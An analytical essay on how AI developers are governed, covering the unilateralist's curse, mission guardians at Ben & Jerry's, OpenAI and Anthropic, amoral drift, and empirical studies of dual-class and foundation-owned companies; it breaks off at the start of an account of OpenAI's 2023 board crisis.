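When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for a similar reason, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The problem doesn't depend on greed, since everyone in the model wants what is best for all, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and one person who thought the rabbits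 harmless was enough for it to happen.

The curse limits what better governance at one company can achieve. If all five companies leave the decision to one person, the chance of a harmful release is 58%. If one of them instead requires a majority vote of seven people who judge independently, the chance falls only to 51%, and it would still be 50% if that company shut down. If four companies adopt the majority vote and one does not, the chance is 21%, about three times what it would be if all five adopted it.

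*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026. But Zuckerberg declined to join a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that every lab could act by itself and had good reason to, because people won't use AI agents that disobey them and labs face heavy liability for harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same.

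Zuckerberg is right that a lab can pause alone, but the pause protects the public only from that lab's mistakes. His incentives also work best for harms that customers notice or courts can compensate, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's ability to pay. His position does have a legal advantage, because agreements between competitors to slow down may violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals now use the same argument, according to Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*.

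Companies can reduce the curse without an agreement if each requires a wider margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four parties could act alone, each should act only if it estimates the value to be above 1, rather than above zero. In the example here, that would cut the chance of a harmful release by any of four companies from 50% to about 9%. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. But this remedy requires a leader to accept that being the only one in favor is evidence of being wrong. Founders who won control to pursue a vision that others doubted may be the least likely to accept this.

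Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a 1975 conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work, though it didn't require anyone to give up a lead worth billions of dollars.

Critics reply that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent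 action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. If the second answer is right, the curse is probably a serious problem for AI, because competition pushes companies to release models rather than hold them back.

### Harm to people without votes

The model assumes that every judge is trying to estimate the effect on everyone. Suppose instead that the judges consider only the company's interests, and that a release is worth +1 to the company and −2 to the rest of the world, so its total value is still −1. A single judge approves it 84% of the time, and a majority of seven approves it 98.5% of the time. The larger board is better at working out what is good for the company, so it is more likely to approve a release that harms everyone else.

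Adding directors does not help if they all overlook the same people's interests, as the law encourages directors of an ordinary company to do. OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety counters this bias, and Anthropic's public benefit status does so more weakly, but neither makes the directors' errors more independent of one another.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether the people affected should vote too, but leave open who should vote. In their example, two of the three parties able to act think they should go ahead, while nearly all of the millions who would bear the consequences disagree. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act is skewed, because it leaves out anyone who gave up that ability after deciding the project was a bad idea. In AI, that would exclude researchers who quit the field because they thought it too dangerous.

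No company could hold a public vote on each release, and much of the evidence voters would need may be too dangerous to publish. Regulators and mission guardians can represent the public instead, but they have to judge what the public would want, and the public cannot easily correct their mistakes.

### Successors and political power

The model also holds the quality of judgment fixed, but founders eventually leave or die. Suppose a founder's successor is less skilled and makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of approving the harmful release rises from 15.9% to 31%. If the same person instead replaced one member of an independent board of seven, the board's chance of approving it would rise only from 1.5% to 2.2%. Succession is a particular concern at SpaceX, where Musk's heirs could inherit his high-vote shares.

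Some dangers would exist even if no one made an error. In September 2026 Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, according to Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. People could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. Zuckerberg shares the second fear, and in his August essay he argues that safety depends on a balance of power. He has also said it is "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to be aligned with everyone at once, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*.

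Zuckerberg's answer to concentrated power is to give everyone a personal AI agent. This would spread the use of AI, but Meta would still decide what its agents refuse to do and could change those rules for billions of people at once. His argument about concentrated power is also a reason to limit his control of Meta.

A vote can reduce this danger by requiring more people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or warn the public. Averaging their judgements does not remove the danger, because someone who uses AI to take power is not making a random mistake.

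Concern about concentrated power seems to favour having more founders who decide separately, while the unilateralist's curse favours fewer, because any one of them could release a harmful system alone. If each of five founders independently has a 15.9% chance of releasing a harmful system, the chance that at least one does is 58%. Letting one founder decide for the whole industry would reduce the chance to 15.9%, but would give that person extraordinary power. A joint decision by several independent people avoids both problems better than either arrangement.

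### Weaknesses of committees

Committees can fail too. Members who rely on the same staff and tests are likely to share errors, and a committee can also deadlock. If each of seven independent judges had a veto, a harmful release would almost never go ahead, but they would block a beneficial one 70% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Blocking a useful model can also do harm, for instance if defenders need it to repair software before criminals attack. A majority vote is less likely to cause deadlock than a veto.

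Like Zuckerberg at Meta, the few trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board were not elected by anyone outside the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees now choose new trustees themselves, which may produce a group that thinks alike.

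Having several trustees helps somewhat, because the trust can keep working if one of them dies, loses interest or becomes reckless. If five independent trustees voted on the harmful release themselves, a majority would approve it 3.1% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one person. But the trustees act through the directors they choose, so having several trustees makes a mistaken release less likely only if those directors judge the risks independently of one another and of the founders.

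## Legal scholarship on whether mission guardians can hold

Trustees and foundation directors can restrain a company only if they are willing to use their power and can enforce their decisions. Most legal scholars who doubt them expect them to give way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that this may happen but argue that these guardians may also act so unwisely that they hurt investors and defeat their own mission.

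Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because they control a company funded by people who cannot replace them. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Guardians therefore have little to gain personally from a good decision or to lose from a bad one.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians who could override them for a mission sharply at odds with profit. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

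### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. They kept control through dual-class shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

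Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. It also directed the company's charitable giving. Nine of its eleven members chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed.

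Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. The board later said in court that it had objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had agreed to keep it open.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board objected to sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law does not let a company sell in some places and refuse to sell in others, so Zinger could not stop selling only in those territories. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes. The website staff answered to him, so the board sent its own statement to NBC.

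At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion. Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and the mission "double trouble".

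The board then sued Unilever. Under a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The board sued again in 2024, partly because Unilever had rejected the charities the board chose.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the term limit and the code.

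The case is less clear than Fried and Reiter's summary of it. Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021, so nobody can say how much of the $10 billion loss the boycott caused. The directors failed to stop the sales but won some money for causes they supported. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The outcome also supports the opposite worry, that guardians are too weak. The board's directors had enough power to start a fight with Unilever, but they lost because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the assets.

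Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second case of double trouble, because it endangered investors and ended with most of the directors responsible leaving, followed later by several safety-minded researchers. As in the first case, the guardians had the legal power to act but could not make their decision last.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

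Charitable bodies have controlled some large companies without comparable trouble. The Hershey Trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure investors in OpenAI, because OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profit. The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation both depend on their companies' profits, the first to support a school and the second to pay for medical research and other grants.

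Other companies with a controlling mission body, such as Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, have no outside investors to upset. Still, the comparison with Hershey has some merit. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and makes grants, so its grantmaking goal depends on profit, while another of its goals may conflict with profit.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will probably move towards maximizing profit whatever their charters require. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to explain why public companies lose their social commitments even when many shareholders support those commitments.

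Their explanation begins with a takeover bid. Suppose shares in a careful AI developer trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to abandon its safety testing offers $110. A shareholder would give up $30 a share to keep the testing, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, she weighs an expected harm of 3 cents a share against a gain of $10. She sells, as does everyone who reasons the same way, and the bid succeeds even though all of them would have preferred it to fail.

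A board that expects a takeover bid may cut safety testing beforehand to raise the share price and keep control. Even without a bidder, directors may cut it because they believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

Hart and Zingales suggest several defenses, including dual-class shares and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. Founder control and mission guardians therefore address the same problem by taking the decision away from dispersed shareholders.

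The Harvard chapter replies that, in AI, "superstakeholders" may be a greater threat than shareholders. These are people and companies that a developer depends on and that also have a large stake in its future profits, such as engineers paid in stock and technology companies that both invest in a developer and supply it. AI developers need scarce talent and enormous computing resources, so these groups can pressure a board without casting a vote. The chapter cites Altman's return to OpenAI, which Microsoft and the company's employees brought about together.

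Altman's return shows that staff and suppliers can defeat a board, but it is weaker evidence that money was their motive. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. Staff who joined a company for its mission could put the same pressure on a board that wanted to abandon safety. The theory is most convincing about suppliers, who have less reason to put the mission before their own business.

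### How start-ups raise money

Venture investors usually provide money in stages and take board seats in return, while founders and employees hold stock that becomes valuable if the company grows. OpenAI departed from this pattern in 2019 when it capped investors' profits and told investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic did not cap profits, but it gave the power to choose most of the board to trustees who have no claim on those profits.

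Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, studies how AI start-ups structure themselves to protect a mission. Fried and Reiter cite his work for three ways a company can come under pressure despite an unusual structure. Investors can demand less emphasis on safety before they fund the next round. Large technology companies can use their influence over a start-up to advance their own interests. An indispensable founder can refuse to put safety first. None of these pressures depends on votes, so moving votes from investors to trustees does not remove them.

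OpenAI's restructuring shows the first kind of pressure. The investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company, and this appears to have been one reason for the change. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would also have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI went on to remove the profit caps, but it kept the nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

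Weiss does not think every concession to investors harms the public. He told Lawfare, a legal publication, that society could benefit if a different structure helped OpenAI attract capital and talent on better terms and so build AI in a way it otherwise could not. Society would benefit only if OpenAI is more careful than the rivals it would overtake.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. He argued in 2023 that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive" because developers need so much money. In 2024 he added that state attorneys general, who usually enforce the duties of nonprofit directors, are too busy and understaffed to do it well.

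After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Tallarita and Kevin Frazier discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Tallarita's earlier arguments suggest that such a commitment will last only if the company can survive without the next investor's approval and someone with enough time and money can enforce the commitment.

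### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic was much less likely than OpenAI to suffer a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic's trustees may consider profit in any decision, while OpenAI's directors must ignore it on safety matters. The trustees also have less direct power, with no veto over major transactions.

Fried and Reiter thought the most important provision was one they called a "kill switch", which let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. They expected the threat of it to discourage extreme decisions, so investors might never need to use it.

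AI Lab Watch's 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* described the same provision as a possibly fatal weakness. It said Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

Fried and Reiter answer that shareholders would be unlikely to use the switch if humanity were really in danger. But people usually disagree about a danger before it happens. Shareholders who have not seen the trustees' evidence may think a long delay is unreasonable, and Fried and Reiter expect them to use the switch in that case.

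Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they take no position on whether society would be better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also expect OpenAI's current guardians to be fairly passive in the short run, because rivals have caught up, engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and lower profits would leave the Foundation with less money to give away.

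They think the danger of reckless guardians will grow as successors with different views take over. The first members of the independent board that Unilever accepted in 2000 had been serving quietly as directors of Ben & Jerry's, and nobody foresaw the dispute that began 21 years later.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's lawyers Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain that the supermajority needed to override the trustees was designed to rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Investors would find it harder to remove the trustees just as Fried and Reiter expect the risk of bad trustees to increase. But if the greatest danger comes from the technology, the trustees would also need the most protection at that point.

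### Design advice for guardians

The two groups' arguments conflict on who should be able to remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter favor letting a large majority of investors do it. Anyone worried about amoral drift would object that this gives the power to people who profit from a release. A court or public official could instead remove guardians who neglected or abused their role, but would need the time and expertise that Tallarita doubts attorneys general have. Fixed term limits would help under either view, if the company set them in advance. Magnum introduced its limit during a dispute and applied it to directors already serving, which made it look like a way to remove opponents.

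Guardians need more than financial independence, because one with no shares may still want to use the company to advance another cause. Mittal chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board and was also a trustee of its charitable foundation, which supported a nonprofit she ran. Precise limits on the mission can reduce the risk of such conflicts. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and ingredients, and that it broke a requirement to be nonpartisan. The board believed that its responsibility for the social mission covered the decision. An AI company's guardians could have the same argument over whether "safety" includes military contracts or the effect of AI on jobs.

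Fried and Reiter think the OpenAI Foundation's shares make its directors less likely to destroy the company, but someone worried about mission drift would see the same shares as a reason for the directors to approve a risky release. A fixed endowment would give guardians money of their own without tying it to the company's profits.

Guardians also need a budget that the company cannot cut during a dispute. Ben & Jerry's independent directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the brand's charitable foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, after saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. Fried and Reiter write that Anthropic gives its trust a modest amount for expenses. A contract could guarantee the guardians' funding for several years and require an outside auditor to check how they spend it.

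Information and staff matter just as much. Ben & Jerry's directors could not control the wording of the company's announcement because they had no authority over its employees. Guardians at an AI company would need researchers who report to them, direct access to test results, and a right to publish their objections with dangerous details removed.

Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. This would address part of this problem, because a board majority could not abolish the committee. A general rule would also help with another of Fried and Reiter's worries, that companies without guardians will take up the profitable projects that companies with guardians refuse. But the committee's members would still depend on whoever elects the board, and a law limited to start-ups might not cover Meta or the newly listed Anthropic.

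The Harvard chapter advises paying attention to everyone who holds or receives equity. A company could, for example, bar senior staff from selling their stock for many years, so that they would also lose money if an accident happened later. It could also negotiate supply contracts that suspend penalties while a safety committee is holding back a model. Suppliers would probably charge for such a term, but it would make a delay easier to afford.

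### Arguments that Anthropic's share offering overtook

Fried and Reiter expected a public offering to dilute the founders' holdings, making it harder for the founders to stop other investors from using the kill switch. The founders' Class F share prevents new stock from diluting their votes.

Another of their points was out of date by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. Under the charter they studied, certain decisions listed in an unpublished agreement could require approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. The trust's four directors were only 57% of the seven-member board, so they might not have been able to make those decisions alone. By October 2026 the rule was no longer in the charter. Its removal strengthened the trust's majority, although one of the trust's four seats now needs an additional approval.

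The takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described is also much smaller at Anthropic, because the founders and the trust's directors can each block a sale. The Harvard chapter's warning about staff and suppliers still applies, because those groups' influence doesn't depend on votes.

The biggest change may be to the kill switch. Fried and Reiter predicted in a summary of their paper that future companies with guardians would copy the switch because it protects investors. But if Zvi Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, the switch no longer protects Anthropic's outside investors. The trustees would instead depend on the support of the stock-owning employees, whom the Harvard chapter describes as a threat to the mission.

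## Statistical studies of founder-controlled and foundation-owned companies

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had combined profit-seeking investors with guardians of a conflicting mission, too few for a statistical study. Founder control and foundation ownership are much more common, and economists have compared hundreds of such companies with others. Most of their studies are about whether these companies were worth more, lasted longer or invented more. The usual measure of value is Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A q of 3 means investors value each dollar of assets at three dollars.

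### Votes and economic stakes

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies. According to a review by Adams and Ferreira (2026), *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, the list covers 1995 to 2002 and about 6% of the companies in a standard financial database. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the economic stake. Because the two percentages vary separately, Gompers and colleagues could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more votes.

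The result about votes is less secure. Founders do not receive votes at random, so Gompers and colleagues looked for company traits that predict dual-class status but should not affect value directly, such as being named after a person. When they relied only on these predictors, the effect of votes almost entirely lost statistical significance, while the effect of the economic stake generally kept it. Adams and Ferreira doubt this correction too, because a company named after a person probably has a founder or family involved, which could affect its value directly.

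Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to find out which decisions cost shareholders money. The ratio of insiders' percentage of the votes to their percentage of the economic stake averaged 2.2 across 503 companies from 1995 to 2003. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, an extra dollar of company cash was worth 8 cents less to shareholders, and the chief executive earned about $1.05 million more a year, compared with an average of $3.5 million. The share price's response to acquisitions was also about one percentage point worse over five days.

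In the same study, insiders with many votes and a small ownership stake were less likely to change course when outsiders objected. Among the quarter of acquisitions that the stock market liked least, companies with the lowest ratios of insider votes to ownership had a 9.3% predicted chance of withdrawing the deal, compared with 0.6% for those with the highest. The estimate is imprecise because companies withdrew only 24 of the 434 deals in the sample. The situation resembles a dispute over an AI release, except that these investors were objecting to the effect on their own wealth.

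Zuckerberg's ratio of voting share to ownership share at Meta is about 4.5, and Musk's at SpaceX is only about 2 because he owns so much of the stock. Anthropic's founders have a ratio above 5, but this overstates their power because the trust elects most of the board. Adams and Ferreira note that a high ratio can result from many votes or from a small stake, and the study does not separate the two.

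### How the effect on value changes with age

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compares 563 dual-class companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class companies. Each was paired with a company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and was between half and twice its size. If several companies qualified, the one with the closest profitability was chosen. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of 14%. The premium then faded and became a discount seven to nine years after listing.

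The early premium came from companies with young founders. Dual-class companies whose founders still held a top job and were 49 or younger at listing had a Tobin's q about 0.57 higher over the first six years than single-class companies run by other managers. Dual-class companies with older founders had no significant premium, and Musk was in his mid-fifties when SpaceX listed.

The later discount appeared mainly at companies where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their economic stake by a growing margin. Cremers and colleagues conclude that shareholders unconnected to the founder should vote on the dual-class structure after about seven years, since only about a fifth of companies give it up voluntarily within a decade. Meta has been listed for fourteen years, while SpaceX listed only in June 2026.

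Results vary by sample, however. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found in 2008 that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s traded at a discount from the start. Adams and Ferreira suggest that this is partly because fewer dual-class companies then were founder-led technology businesses, and more were subsidiaries that a parent company had partly sold.

Companies that change their share structure provide a better test, because each can be compared with its own past. In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) examined 186 listed companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1971 and 2022, and 224 that abolished them. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in q at companies that switched and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that did not. In the year of adoption, q rose by 0.21 more at companies that adopted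 dual-class shares than at the comparison companies. Most of the gain lasted five years, but it had essentially disappeared after ten. Abolition had roughly the opposite effect.

Investors' immediate reactions also depended on the company's age. When a company that had been public for 12 years or less announced plans to adopt dual-class shares, its stock beat the market by 2.9% over the surrounding week. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, making it slightly negative.

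The two groups' values had moved in parallel before the switch, which makes it less likely that the successful companies were already pulling ahead. But a founder may take more votes because he privately expects good news, which would not show up in past trends. Kim and colleagues partly address this by using a difference in exchange rules. Until 1986, the New York Stock Exchange did not let its companies have dual-class shares, while two rival exchanges did. Companies on the rival exchanges that adopted them in the early 1980s gained about 0.28 in q compared with similar New York companies, though there were only 22 such cases.

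Kim and colleagues agree with Cremers and colleagues about how the benefit fades, but they are more wary of sunset clauses. In their theory, founders work harder at building a company if they expect to keep their privileges, so an expiry date weakens their effort from the start. They found that abolishing dual-class shares lowered company value only where there was no sunset clause, which suggests that founders with a clause were already putting in less extra effort. If they are right, a sunset clause at an AI developer would do harm before it took effect, though the harm would fall on investors.

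### Innovation

Companies that adopted dual-class shares also produced more patents that others cited, and this increase lasted after the gain in value had disappeared. Kim and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from companies that began to produce cited patents, with less evidence of an increase at companies that already produced them. Companies that abolished dual-class shares saw a lasting decline.

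This result is newer and less settled than the one about value. Adams and Ferreira report that an earlier version of the same research, by Kim and Michaely in 2019, found that dual-class companies became worse at innovation as they aged, relative to other companies. The earlier analysis mainly compared different companies, whereas the new one follows companies through a switch.

The effect may also be smaller in AI. It appeared mainly in industries where equipment and workers are hard to use elsewhere, because a founder there has the most to lose if shareholders dismiss him after he has built the business. AI researchers move easily between rivals, and a developer can rent out its chips. Patent counts are also a poor measure of caution, since a patent on a more dangerous capability counts as much as one on a better safeguard.

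### Returns after a share offering

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard record of American share offerings. In *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), he reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class shares, compared with 3 of 53 in 2014. He also calculated three-year returns for investors who bought at the close of the first day of trading.

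| Companies listing in 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from the market | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

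"Similar companies" here means established ones with about the same market value and ratio of book value to market value. Measured against them, dual-class technology companies did far better than single-class ones, but outside technology the gap was under two points.

The dual-class and single-class technology companies tended to list in different periods, which makes their returns hard to compare. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class group listed in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class group. About a fifth of the single-class group listed in 1999 and 2000, just before and during the collapse of internet stocks. Comparing each company with similar ones removes some of the effect of timing, but probably not all of it. A few huge successes can also greatly raise an average, so the figures do not show that a typical dual-class company did well.

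### Whether chief executives stay longer

In 2025, Aran, Broughman and Pollman tested whether founder control keeps failing chief executives in office, as its critics expect. They studied 79 dual-class companies, each matched to two single-class ones. According to Adams and Ferreira, half of the chief executives at dual-class companies had left within 5.6 years of listing, compared with 4.4 years at single-class companies. The whole gap arose because buyers acquired single-class companies twice as often. In any given year, the chance that a chief executive left without a sale of the company was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones. Poor performance explained a similar proportion of departures in both groups.

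Adams and Ferreira also found no meaningful difference in tenure in their own, larger sample. Cremers and colleagues, however, found that founders stayed longer at dual-class companies. Eight years after listing, 88% still held some leadership role, compared with 76% at other companies. These figures include founders who had moved to a seat on the board.

These studies are a poor guide to Meta and SpaceX because "dual-class" is a much wider category than "founder-controlled". Field and Lowry found that in nearly 60% of dual-class offerings from 1988 to 2017, the chief executive held less than 10% of the votes. Other shareholders could often outvote those chief executives, which they cannot do to Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX.

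### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a self-governing charitable or family body that owns a controlling stake in a business. Bosch in Germany and Hershey in the United States have owners of this kind, but Denmark has enough of these foundations for statistical comparison.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk much as Zuckerberg controls Meta. The foundation's holding company owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, which do not trade and carry ten times as many votes as the listed B shares. The foundation has just over a quarter of the stock but about three-quarters of the votes, enough to decide who fills the board seats that shareholders elect. Nobody can buy control of the foundation, because it has no shareholders.

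Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) likewise found that executives and the directors who supervise them left less often at foundation-owned companies.

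Low borrowing would help a company that wanted to delay a product, because lenders could put less pressure on it. Low management turnover protects both managers who take a long view and those who should be replaced. Longer survival does not necessarily mean better performance, because an owner that never sells can keep a company alive for decades while earning little from it. These findings therefore do not establish that investors in foundation-owned companies earn higher returns.

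Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund some of this research. The original article did not mention the funding, which Thomsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*. The funders had an interest in the results. That does not make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers without such funding would be more convincing.

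A stable foundation can also be careless. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that foundation directors do not answer to profit-driven investors, and that supervision by courts or regulators varies in strength. Tallarita's doubts about overstretched attorneys general raise the same problem for OpenAI.

### Selection and survival

Adams and Ferreira report that Aggarwal and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 American share offerings and found that founders kept more control when private capital was plentiful and they were able to wait. Investors may therefore concede control to founders who can demand it because their companies already look excellent. In that case, the early premium reflects the company rather than its voting structure. Cremers and colleagues say that most of their results also fit this explanation.

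A change in the law can help show the effect of dual-class shares, because it takes the choice away from founders. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof, which found that investors reacted slightly negatively at companies that had used these shares since incorporation and positively at those that had adopted them later. This fits the idea that the benefits of dual-class shares fade as a company ages, although the companies that adopted them later were not necessarily older.

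Companies also leave these samples when they fail or are acquired. Among companies with data on founders, Cremers and colleagues found that only 44% of those with a founder in a top job lasted eight years after listing, compared with 34% of the others. The late discount is therefore measured on a minority of the original companies. The direction of the bias is unclear, because a company may leave the sample through bankruptcy or through a sale at a high price.

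Survival figures for foundation-owned companies have a related problem, because founders often hand over a business that is already established, whether for lack of a suitable heir or to avoid a family quarrel or a tax bill. Suppose that every company, whoever owns it, has a 10% chance of failing in each of its first ten years and a 2% chance in each later year. A new company then has a 19% chance of surviving to age 40, while one that a foundation receives at age ten has a 55% chance. The foundation would appear to have nearly tripled the survival rate, even though ownership had no effect. Comparing companies of the same age removes this error, but founders may still give foundations their strongest businesses.

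OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are young and work in a field that changes every few months. Anthropic's spending commitments also leave it far more exposed to a loss of revenue than a company with little debt. A mission body may make an AI developer's leadership more stable, as foundations seem to do in Denmark, but it does not give the developer the financial independence to afford a long delay.

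### Harm to outsiders

None of these measures includes damage to people outside the company. If a developer earned $1 billion from a model that did $10 billion of damage to strangers, and compensated none of them, its market value would rise and it would count as a success in a study of q. A company could even survive longer because others bear the damage it causes.

Counting disasters directly would not solve the problem, because these samples are too small. If founder control doubled a company's yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, Masulis and colleagues' largest sample, which covers 2,440 company-years, would include about five disasters instead of two or three. That difference could easily arise by chance.

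## Case histories of OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure

The most direct evidence about whether mission guardians can act comes from disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, because none of the statistical studies covers a mission-bound AI developer. In 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, and over the next two years OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development and refused a demand from the Pentagon.

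### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors, and shareholders could not vote them out. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. According to Raconteur, the directors owed their duty to humanity instead of investors, and they could remove the chief executive if they feared that OpenAI was straying from its mission.

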